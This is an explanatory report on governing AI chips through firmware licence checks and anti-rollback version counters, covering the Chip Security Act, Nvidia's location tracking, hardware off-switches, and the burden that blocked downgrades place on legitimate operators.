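The version counter stops users from reinstalling firmware that trusts a stolen regulator's key, as well as firmware that lacks the licence check. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could forge licences for any chip. The manufacturer would have to release firmware containing a new public key and raise the minimum version, because older firmware would still accept the forgeries. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge it.

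### Install, advance, attest, license

For a chip that is already in a data centre, the scheme has four steps. The owner installs release 9.0, which contains the licence check and has security version 4. The chip advances its counter from 3 to 4. It then sends the regulator an attestation report showing both the running version and the new minimum. Finally, the regulator issues licences. Leaving out any step causes a different failure:

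| Missing step | What happens | What the regulator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Install the firmware | The chip keeps running release 8.2 without a licence | Nothing, unless the chip reports |
| Advance the counter | The owner can return to 8.2 at any time | The report shows 9.0 running, but a minimum of 3 |
| Attest | The owner may or may not have done the first two steps | Only what the owner claims |
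| Issue licences | A chip whose owner has complied stops working | The chip has complied |

Petrie wants attestation reports to include the stored minimum because of the case in the second row. If a chip's reports don't yet include it, he hopes the manufacturer can add it.

The order also creates a practical problem, because a chip running 9.0 without a licence will not compute, but it must still produce the report needed to get its first licence. The manufacturer would therefore have to exempt attestation from the licence check. An operator who updated 10,000 chips on the same day would also leave them all idle until the regulator replied. Sending a short first licence with the update would avoid the idle time, but the regulator would then be licensing chips before receiving their reports.

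### How one flawed release stays usable

A chip whose minimum security version is 4 can keep running release 9.0 indefinitely, even after the manufacturer fixes a flaw in that release with 9.2, which has security version 5. The regulator can respond by refusing new licences to chips with a minimum below 5, but whether this helps depends on the flaw. If 9.0 counts cycles too slowly, the chip's owner still needs licences and will have to update to get them. If the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, the refusal has no effect.

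The regulator therefore has leverage over owners only until the owners learn how to skip the check. The manufacturer could release 9.2 without describing the flaw, and the regulator could make a minimum of 5 a condition of the next licence. The manufacturer could then publish the details once the old licences had run out. The wait would be shorter if licences were short and longer if owners had stockpiled them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Someone could still find the flaw during the wait by comparing the two releases.

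Stolen chips are harder to deal with. Suppose a thief has a chip with a minimum of 4 that has stopped working because it has no licence. A year later, someone publishes a way to skip the check in 9.0. The thief installs 9.0 and the chip works again, because nobody could raise the minimum while the chip sat in a warehouse. Petrie wants people independent of the manufacturer to test the design, and he proposes paying researchers who report flaws privately, so that flaws are found before thieves find them.

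### Recording used licences in spare fuses

A chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, or its owner could use one licence forever. Ordinary flash memory isn't secure enough for this record, because the owner can restore an old copy. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, in the same way as the minimum version, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

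His example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

If each licence uses up one fuse, 100 spare fuses last 681 days, or a little under two years. After that the chip cannot record another licence, so it would have to stop working permanently or start accepting used licences.

Larger allowances make the fuses last longer. The table assumes one fuse per licence and a chip that runs continuously at 1.7 GHz.

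| Spare fuses | Cycles per licence | Length of one licence | Total life |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 days | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 18 days | 5 years |
| 30 | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ | 61 days | 5 years |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 183 days | 5 years |

A six-month licence gives the regulator little control, since a chip stolen the day after renewal would work for another six months. Restarts are a bigger problem. In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so every restart uses up a licence and a fuse. With ten fuses, the chip could start only ten times, and servers restart more often than that, if only to install firmware updates. To keep its allowance through a restart, the chip would need to store it in rewritable memory that the owner can't alter, and it could then record its used licences there too.

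Petrie also describes a variant that needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a nonce, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. The chip therefore depends on the regulator at every start. As with Apple's approvals, the owner must not be able to control the nonce.

### New chips

The scheme works best on chips that have not left the factory, because the manufacturer can complete the first two steps and record the chip's attestation key without the buyer's cooperation. Petrie thought this could begin within a year in the best case.

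If a manufacturer includes the licence check in the first firmware it ships for a new model, users may have no older public release to go back to. A development build can still undo the restriction, as a leaked driver did with Nvidia's mining limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060. That driver was newer than the drivers that enforced the limit, so blocking it would probably have required a revocation list on the card, not a version counter. In response, from May 2021 Nvidia shipped RTX 3060 cards that needed a driver with an updated limiter, but this did not affect the cards it had already sold.

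A manufacturer of licensed AI chips could sign development builds with a separate key that chips for sale never accept. A regulator would want to know whether it had done so, because a single development build signed with the production key could remove the licensing restriction from every chip of that model.

### Sold chips whose owners cooperate

An owner has to agree to install the licensing firmware only once. After the counter advances, the chip keeps the restriction even if the owner changes their mind, sells the chip or has it stolen. Without the counter, a regulator would have to rely on everyone who ever held the chip not to downgrade the firmware.

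This matters for smuggling, because chips can pass through a law-abiding company before they reach a forbidden buyer. If that company updated them, they arrive with the licence check in place and soon stop working. Petrie notes that to keep them running, a smuggler would have to keep making false licence applications, and that a regulator who found chips missing during an inspection could stop renewing their licences.

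The hardware has to support the scheme. Nvidia describes the H100's rollback protection in one sentence, from which Petrie concluded that the chip probably has the necessary features, but he couldn't tell how much secure memory is free. For the older A100 cards that lack attestation, a regulator would need to send an inspector.

### Chips that nobody updates

The remaining chips belong to owners who refuse the update or are hiding from the regulator. Such owners do exist. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive acknowledges that people are smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. A version counter can't make these owners update, but regulators and manufacturers have four main ways to pressure them.

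**Export privileges.** Petrie suggests easier approval for future purchases, which could be a strong incentive for a cloud company that buys new chips every year. Nvidia appears to use a similar incentive already. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report claiming that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Such incentives would not influence a buyer who gets chips through smugglers, because that buyer has no official status to lose.

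The threat of voiding a warranty has some force, because hardware in large AI clusters fails regularly and customers would have to pay for replacements. Someone with a smuggled chip can hardly return it to the manufacturer, so this threat also works only on known customers.

Making new drivers require recent firmware also pushes holders of smuggled chips to update, because they too want faster software and support for new kinds of model. This works slowly, since they can keep using older software, just as PlayStation 3 owners could keep Linux by not updating. A capable company could also modify an open-source driver to remove the requirement. A new driver helps the regulator permanently only if it also advances the version counter.

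Expiring licences keep updated chips from ending up without the licence check after a theft, but they have no effect on a chip that has never had the check, since nothing on it expires.

If a chip's holder has no relationship with the manufacturer, the only pressure to update the firmware comes from new drivers, and a determined holder can resist it for years. The number of such chips will fall as they break or become too slow to be worth running.

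### Intel's removal of AVX-512

Intel had a similar problem with chips it had already sold. Its Alder Lake desktop processors, released in November 2021, combine large, fast cores with small, efficient ones. Only the large cores had circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits of data at a time. Intel did not officially support it on these processors, but some motherboards let owners switch it on if they turned off the small cores.

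In early 2022 Intel removed the option with new microcode, which the processor loads from the motherboard's firmware each time it starts. Owners could keep AVX-512 by keeping or reinstalling older motherboard firmware, and some motherboard makers let owners choose the older microcode from a menu. Intel then began disabling the circuits with fuses in newly made processors. Firmware could not undo that, but processors already sold were not affected.

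Intel was blocking an unsupported feature, so it had little reason to fight its customers over it. The case still shows that companies between the chip maker and the owner can weaken a restriction. Motherboard makers delivered Intel's update, and some saw an advantage in letting people avoid it. Server makers deliver much of the firmware for AI chips, and a regulator could not assume that they would all want a licence check to succeed.

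### The Chip Security Act

US policy is moving towards tracking exported chips rather than licensing their use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered for the annual defence bill, contains a full text of the Chip Security Act dated June 28, 2026. The Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

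Commerce could choose from several kinds of mechanism:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- regular statements by a US company, or another company that Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks, in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server using secure software or firmware
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

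The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but they come from people and need no signature from the chip.

The Act also specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Petrie's licence check would count as a kill switch on any ordinary reading because it stops an unlicensed chip from computing, so the Act would not direct Commerce to require it.

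Commerce keeps some discretion, because the wording covers only what the Act itself does not order and preserves Commerce's other export-control powers. The Act also calls for Commerce to consider whether it could relax export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. Petrie expected manufacturers to accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

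The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law, though its final wording is less certain. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to put three export-control measures into the defence bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Act and two other bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

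The text of the combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on sales to China, including a cap on shipments of certain chips at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The article does not mention the Chip Security Act, so it doesn't show whether the combined bill kept the June wording.

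### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company gave no start date for the requirement (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

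Fleet Intelligence is software that uses data from the server and the delay in its communications to judge where a chip is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within *t* milliseconds can be at most

*d* = 100 × *t* km

from the server that asked. A reply within 3 milliseconds puts it within 300 km. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Voltgrid News reports an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Over that distance, the round trip takes only a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the network matter. That is good enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not one data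 centre from its neighbour.

### Does tracking need a minimum version?

The June text of the Act sets no minimum firmware version, and Nvidia's announcement of its requirement doesn't mention one. Inspections and company statements don't need a minimum version because neither depends on which firmware the chip runs.

Location checks depend less on a minimum firmware version than licence checks do. If an owner reinstalls old firmware to remove a licence check, the chip works normally and nobody outside may notice. Removing a location check this way makes the chip stop responding to checks, which is itself a warning. The June text allows Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after reasonable time for repairs. A regulator with a complete register of chips could then follow up on any that stop responding.

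A minimum version matters when the owner wants to fake the answer to a location check. Suppose an old release has a flaw that lets the owner copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. The owner reinstalls that release, copies the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore and ships the chip to China. The computer then answers every location check from Singapore. Raising the minimum version above that release would prevent this, but only if it happened before the owner copied the key. After that, the regulator would have to stop trusting that chip's key.

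The June text makes this problem more likely because it steers Commerce away from location checks that need new hardware and towards software and firmware, which owners may be able to downgrade. But within two years of enactment, Commerce would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including how easily someone could tamper with them and what it would cost to do so at scale. It could then take up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce might not set a rule on minimum versions by this route until December 2030. It could also include one in its first rule, due within a year.

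### Arguments about feasibility and strength

The chip industry's main objection to the Act is that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, recalls that Nvidia's private reaction was "of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's view that a location check is possible, but it is weaker evidence that one would withstand an owner determined to deceive it. The objection also applies mainly to location checks, and Commerce could choose inspections or company statements instead.

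Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, criticises the March version as too weak. It called for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows the date can move evidence elsewhere before the inspectors arrive. She also considers the deadlines far too long. The June text keeps the word "periodic" and the one-year deadline, but it no longer demands verification "to the maximum extent practicable". It demands verification only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support, so Commerce could write either a strong rule or a weak one.

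Nvidia's chief executive told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That is a fair point about Fleet Intelligence, which reaches only customers who deal openly with Nvidia. It is also an argument for a legal register of chips.

Licensing raises a different dispute, over whether firmware can resist physical attacks by the chip's owner. Petrie accepts that his design is vulnerable to them, but argues that they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Cheap boards automated the electrical attack on the Xbox 360, which gives some reason to doubt his argument. However, an AI chip is a harder target, and ruining one by mistake costs far more. Nobody has published a test that would show whether attacks on AI chips would be as hard to repeat as Petrie suggests.

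Petrie wants a regulator, not the manufacturer, to decide who gets licences, because a manufacturer might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. But the manufacturer still signs the firmware, so it could give a favoured customer a new release that lacks the licence check, and the version counter would not block it. A chip could prevent this by requiring the regulator's signature on the firmware too, but the regulator would then have to sign every bug fix and would share responsibility for bad updates.

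### Putting the control in hardware

If the licence check is part of the chip's circuits, the owner cannot remove it by installing old firmware. In a later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes building thousands of small, independent security blocks into each chip. Each block would generate its own random number, check a signed licence against it and stop part of the chip's work if the licence is missing or wrong.

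The large number of blocks is a defence against physical attack. Suppose an attacker has to disable 1,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation breaks down if one weakness affects every block. Identical blocks might all fail in response to the same voltage change, or all accept a licence that exploits the same design error. The proposal includes alternative block designs for this reason.

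| | Licence check in firmware, with a counter | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Can it cover chips already sold? | Yes, if their owners install it | No |
| Can the owner remove it with old firmware? | Only if the minimum is too low | No |
| Can the manufacturer fix a flaw in it? | Yes, on chips whose owners update | Only in newly made chips |
| What must a physical attacker defeat? | The start-up checks, the meter or the stop mechanism | Most or all of the blocks |

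The security module that CNAS proposes lies between the two, because it is hardware that enforces rules on updatable firmware, so it still needs protection against downgrades.

Petrie sees firmware and hardware as stages of one plan. In 2024 he cited an estimate that a hardware version would take two to four years. He designed the licences so that both versions could use the same files and approval process, so a regulator could start with firmware and keep its procedures when the new chips arrived. The older chips would stay in use alongside the new ones for years and would still depend on their version counters.

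## What happens to legitimate users when new firmware has bugs

An anti-rollback counter rejects old firmware whatever the owner's reason for wanting it. Most people who go back to an earlier version do so because the new one crashes or doesn't work with something else they need, not to evade a rule. Going back is quick, and it helps even if nobody knows yet what the bug is. Once the counter has advanced, the owner can't go back and has to wait for the manufacturer to fix the bug.

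Android Authority calls downgrading a "safety net" for phone enthusiasts when an update drains the battery or includes a graphics driver that breaks their software. Operators of AI chips also downgrade to deal with faulty updates. A user guide from AMD (2025) describes an update tool for Instinct MI200 accelerators that includes several older firmware versions and lets the administrator choose which one to restore. Nvidia's procedure for forcing a downgrade serves the same purpose.

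### A refused downgrade and a dead device

A blocked downgrade can leave the owner with a working device or an unusable one, depending on when the device checks the version. If it checks the old image before overwriting anything, it rejects the image and keeps running the new version. If it checks only at start-up, the installer may already have replaced the working firmware with an image that the device won't start, leaving it "bricked". The counter blocks the old firmware equally well in both cases, so adding a check at installation doesn't weaken the protection a regulator relies on.

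The outcome was milder for one Lenovo laptop. In *No, you can't downgrade T14 Gen 3 AMD's UEFI BIOS*, nobuto-m describes trying in May 2024 to replace version 1.49 of the BIOS, a PC's start-up firmware, on a ThinkPad with an AMD processor. Lenovo had withdrawn 1.49 over a problem with its cloud service, and the owner suspected that the firmware was also causing a different fault. With the laptop's Secure Rollback Prevention setting turned off, the Linux update tool offered five older versions, but the laptop rejected the downgrade when it restarted. Attempts using Lenovo's update disc and from Windows also failed.

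The cause was a second protection, in AMD's security processor, that only the manufacturer controls. Version 1.49 fixed several security flaws, and Lenovo warned in its release notes that owners could not return to an earlier version after installing it. The laptop kept working, but its owner was stuck on a version that Lenovo had stopped offering.

In July 2018, Xiaomi added rollback protection to a beta version of its MIUI 10 software for the Redmi Note 5 Pro. Some owners who disliked the beta reinstalled the stable MIUI 9, and their phones no longer started. XDA Developers' *Xiaomi's Anti-Rollback Protection Explained* traces nearly all of these failures to TWRP, an unofficial installer that didn't compare version numbers. The phone's own boot loader and Xiaomi's installation tool did compare them, and would have rejected the old software without harming the phone.

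XDA Developers found that Xiaomi had not told these owners about the change beforehand. In a forum notice quoted by Gadgets 360, the company cited "system stability" and security, warned that a downgrade would brick the phone, and directed owners of bricked phones to a service centre. Repairs needed an emergency mode that Xiaomi had restricted to authorised accounts, so some owners paid strangers for access to one. Xiaomi's later updates still gave owners reason to downgrade. According to PiunikaWeb, a moderator on the company's forum later admitted that its Android 11 update was buggy on every model and called returning to Android 10 a "no-brainer".

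### Google's spare copy that would not start

Google raised the minimum version on the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a with Android 13 in August 2022, because the previous boot loader had a security flaw. Android Police quotes two warnings Google published with the update that owners would be unable to return to existing Android 12 releases. Google was more open than Xiaomi had been, but the change could still leave a phone unusable as a side effect.

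A Pixel keeps two copies of its system, one of them a spare. After the Android 13 update, the spare was still Android 12 with the old boot loader, but the phone had already raised its minimum boot loader version. If the owner then installed a faulty build over the main copy, the phone fell back to the spare, whose boot loader was below the minimum, and would not start. 9to5Google's *Google posts additional instructions for Pixel 6 owners that flashed Android 13* (2022) reports that Google's remedy was to install Android 13 over the spare copy too. Google said the risk was very low for the overwhelming majority of owners with locked phones, since their next monthly update would replace the spare copy.

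Nvidia's DRIVE platform avoids this problem by raising its minimum only to the lower of its two copies' versions, so the flawed boot loader stays usable until the owner has updated both. Google has kept its own approach, raising the minimum again for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in its May 2025 update and for the Pixel 10 in May 2026. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* gives the same instructions about the spare slot for both updates.

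A Pixel stuck in certain recovery states may need software that is available only inside Google. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reports that owners have complained about this for years.

### OnePlus and the "temporary" block

Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (January 19, 2026) reported that new software for the OnePlus 13, 13T, 15 and Ace 5 burned a fuse on installation. Returning to older software could then brick the phone, and the only way to undo the change was to replace the motherboard. OnePlus had reportedly also withdrawn its official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13.

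Eight days later, OnePlus answered that it had "temporarily paused the ability to downgrade" to strengthen security. It promised to restore downgrades in the next routine update, according to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). Until then, it told owners who wanted an older version to contact after-sales service.

Burning a fuse is permanent, so if the reports of a fuse are right, the only official way for OnePlus to restore downgrades on those phones is to reissue the older software with a higher security version. *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, from the hobbyist site Droidwin, reports that OnePlus gradually began releasing new downgrade packages, but doesn't give their security versions.

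### What a bad release does to an AI cluster

A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, so one crashed server can hold up all the others. Suppose a firmware bug crashes each server once every 1,000 days on average. Someone with a single server would probably never connect the crash with the firmware. An operator with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers and would see

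1,250 / 1,000 = 1.25 crashes a day.

A worse bug could stop the whole cluster. If all 10,000 GPUs stood idle for two weeks while the manufacturer prepared a fix, the operator would lose

10,000 × 24 × 14 = 3.36 million GPU-hours,

or about $6.7 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Operators normally limit this risk by updating a few servers first and keeping the rest on the version they trust. A licensing rule with a single deadline for every chip would take that precaution away.

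New firmware sometimes fixes a fault. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page for the XE9680, an AI server, describes H100 and H200 GPUs that disappear from the machine and may come back after a power cycle. Dell links the fault to the retimers, small chips that clean up the signals between a server's parts, and recommends newer firmware. A minimum version does no harm in that case, but it does when the update itself introduces the fault, as Nvidia's HGX package 1.6.0 did.

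An operator also has to restore a combination of software versions that work together, which is harder than restoring one file. Nvidia supports its 26.07.2 firmware bundle for the DGX H100 and H200 with four named operating system releases. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for the DGX B200, an owner can't update that server's GPU firmware alone and has to install firmware for the entire GPU tray. If a counter blocks the old version of one part, the operator may be unable to return to the combination it tested, even if the bug is in a different part.

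According to the same page, from bundle 26.07.1 onward the retimer firmware can't be rolled back with the rest of the tray, even though the older bundles contain the identical version. Nvidia attributes this to a design limitation, not a version mismatch. Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for the DGX H100 and H200 lists the same limitation from bundle 26.07.2. The operator still has the right retimer firmware, but has to work out why the installation failed.

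Owners may even need an old release to install a new one. B200 GPU firmware from before version 97.00.5E stores its data in a format that releases after 97.00.7C can't use, so a direct update may fail. Nvidia tells owners to install a version in between first. A version counter on the chip would allow that intermediate step, because a GPU still running old firmware should also have a low minimum version. An installation server that approved only the newest release could leave a spare GPU with old firmware unable to update.

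Returning to an old driver can also make a GPU fail attestation. Nvidia warns that Hopper GPUs with repaired memory may fail attestation on drivers before r550.127.05. If an operator went back to one of those drivers to avoid a bug, such a GPU could fail a regulator's attestation check even though nobody had tampered with it.

### Waiting before advancing the counter

The simplest remedy is to release the firmware, wait, and advance the counter only if no serious bug turns up. Suppose serious bugs take 20 days to surface on average, with times that follow an exponential distribution. A bug that nobody has found yet is then equally likely to appear on any given day, however long the firmware has been out. A wait of *w* days catches this share of the bugs:

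1 − e^(−*w*/20)

| Days before the counter advances | Serious bugs caught | Serious bugs missed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 39% | 61% |
| 30 | 78% | 22% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 90 | 99% | 1% |

The first 30 days catch 78 bugs in every hundred and the next 30 catch only 17 more. The downgrade stays open throughout.

When a release fixes an ordinary security flaw, the wait gives intruders extra days to exploit it, though none may try. When a release adds a licence check, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who knows from the first day that release 8.2 lacks the check. An owner who reinstalls release 8.2 on day 29 and then stops updating keeps it for good, so a 30-day wait can mean permanently losing control of some chips.

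The 20-day average is only an illustration, and it would depend on how many chips ran the new release. If a rare bug surfaces at a rate proportional to that number, a release installed on a tenth of the chips would take 200 days on average to reveal it. A 30-day wait would then catch only

1 − e^(−30/200) ≈ 14%.

### Staged rollouts and recovery images

In a staged rollout, the manufacturer sends new firmware to a small group first and to everyone else later. This limits the damage to the first group if a bug hits every machine within hours, but it works poorly for rare bugs, as the last calculation shows. The manufacturer can also stop an update for the machines that have trouble with it. *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reports that Microsoft did this in July 2026 when a Secure Boot update failed on some Windows 11 PCs. Smaller first groups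 might have limited the trouble from the August 2024 update that stopped some Linux installations from starting, and would have reduced the number of consoles at risk in the 2009 Xbox 360 boot loader update.

A staged rollout leaves the last group without the licence check the longest. Exempting machines that fail also gives owners who dislike the check a reason to report failures. The manufacturer could choose the groups at random and ask for evidence of each fault. A regulator could also set a final update deadline for everyone, several weeks after the first group's update.

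A recovery image is a small, separately stored program that starts when the main firmware can't and does little except install another version. It can restore a chip that won't start, but if every permitted version has the bug, the owner still has no good version to install. A recovery image barely weakens downgrade prevention, provided it applies the same version check and can't run computing jobs.

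The manufacturer has to keep the recovery image above the minimum version and test it on the whole machine. The Pixel's problem was that its spare copy was not kept above the minimum. Nvidia's *Known Issues* page for the GB200 describes a system that tries a second copy of its start-up firmware if the first is damaged. With an earlier release, this worked for one of the two processors and failed for the other.

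Giving owners access to recovery tools is harder. Xiaomi locked its phones' emergency mode because unofficial resellers had been using it to install different software without unlocking the phones. An AI chip maker would also be tempted to restrict access to its repair tools.

### Reissuing the old code with the licence check

An owner who wants release 8.2 back usually wants its stability and may not care whether it has a licence check. The manufacturer can take the code of 8.2, add the check, and sign the result as a new release, 8.3, with security version 4. On a chip whose minimum is 4, the choices are then as follows:

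| Release | Code | Security version | Licence check? | Will the chip start it? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 8.2 | Last year's | 3 | No | No |
| 9.0 | New, with the bug | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 8.3 | Last year's, plus the check | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The owner gets working firmware again, and the licence check stays in force because every image the chip will start, at version 4 or above, contains it. The counter doesn't have to increase, so this uses no fuses. Every other remedy either fails to restore the old behaviour or leaves 8.2 usable for a time.

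Google did something similar for the Pixel 6. On August 29, 2022, two weeks after Android 13 came out, it published modified Android 12 images that contained the repaired boot loader and the higher counter value. A phone on Android 13 could go back to these images but to no other version of Android 12. The images were for app developers, and Google described them as unsuitable for general use. They had no new fixes outside the boot loader and received no automatic security updates.

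The reissued firmware has to contain the licence check, so the plain repackaging that MITRE describes is not enough. If the manufacturer put security version 4 on an unchanged copy of 8.2, every chip with a minimum of 4 would accept firmware without the check. To block that copy, the manufacturer would have to raise the minimum again or add the copy to a revocation list.

Adding the licence check to old firmware may take considerable work. The check in release 9.0 might rely on a new way of storing licences or a newer version of another component, which the manufacturer would have to port to 8.2. The manufacturer would also need to fix any known flaw in 8.2 that lets someone skip the check. This work requires the old source code, the tools that built it and engineers who still understand it. The patched firmware needs its own testing, a new manifest if the chip accepts only approved sets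 of firmware, and new reference values so that verifiers recognise it. After that, every fix to the licence check has to go into both lines of firmware.

The fix also has to arrive quickly, because a cluster may be idle until it does. A manufacturer could have 8.3 ready before it advances any counter. It could also release 8.3 first, with the licence check as the only change, and put the new features in 9.0 later. A small change is less likely to break something, so the wait before advancing the counter could be short. Owners who had trouble with 9.0 would already have a version to return to. This doesn't help if the bug is in the licence check, for example if the chip rejects valid licences, because 8.3 would have the same bug.

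### Repair, resale and control

Even if the manufacturer handles bugs well, owners have reasons to object, the most practical of which is repair. XDA Developers' *Xiaomi needs a better way to unbrick its devices* criticises Xiaomi for requiring a company-approved account to revive a phone. Similarly, an independent repairer of AI servers could be able to replace a broken part but not to install firmware the chip will accept.

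Resale can also cause problems, because the stored minimum stays with the chip. Suppose an operator replaces a failed GPU with a used one whose previous owner had raised the minimum to version 5, while the rest of the cluster runs a tested release at version 4. The used GPU can't run that release, so the operator has to update the whole cluster or find another card. Sellers could prevent this by stating the minimum, if the chip lets them read it, as Xiaomi's phones do. A licence check also lowers a chip's resale value for any buyer who might not get a licence, including honest buyers as well as the smugglers it is meant to deter.

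The broadest objection is that control passes from the owner to whoever signs the firmware. XDA Developers explains that unlocking a phone switches off rollback protection in Google's design but not in Xiaomi's, so a Xiaomi owner has no way to avoid it. It also attributes Xiaomi's restrictions largely to a commercial dispute with resellers, some of whom were adding malware to the phones they sold. A manufacturer can use a version counter for both security and business reasons, and the owner can't easily tell which led it to raise the counter in a particular case.

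A buyer outside the United States also has to worry about the American government, which could require an American chip maker to put a restriction in its next update. The buyer can't undo that once the counter has advanced, so the safest course is to install no updates at all, which leaves known security flaws in place. Something similar happened on a small scale with OnePlus, when Android Authority advised readers who modify their phones not to install the affected updates. Droidwin gave similar advice but conceded that nobody can safely go without security patches for long. A chip maker could reduce the problem by releasing security fixes separately from governance features, but a regulator could then no longer use those fixes to get reluctant owners to install the governance features.

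There is still a good security case for accepting the loss. Android Police writes that an intruder could also downgrade a phone to keep control of it, so the risk isn't limited to owners who choose to downgrade. Android's rollback index is meant to stop this attack. HotHardware's *Android 13 Is A One Way Trip For Pixel 6 Owners* adds that publishing a fix in open-source software also shows everyone the flaw. Old versions therefore become more dangerous over time, and most people never want to go back to them. Blocking downgrades similarly protects a cloud company by preventing an intruder with a stolen administrator password from reinstalling flawed firmware on its servers.

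That argument is weaker for a licence check, because the owner bears the risk of a bad update while other people get the benefit. A law requiring the counter to advance could shift some of that risk back to the manufacturer. It could forbid advancing the counter until a tested release like 8.3 was available, or make the manufacturer pay for downtime if it didn't supply one within a set number of days.
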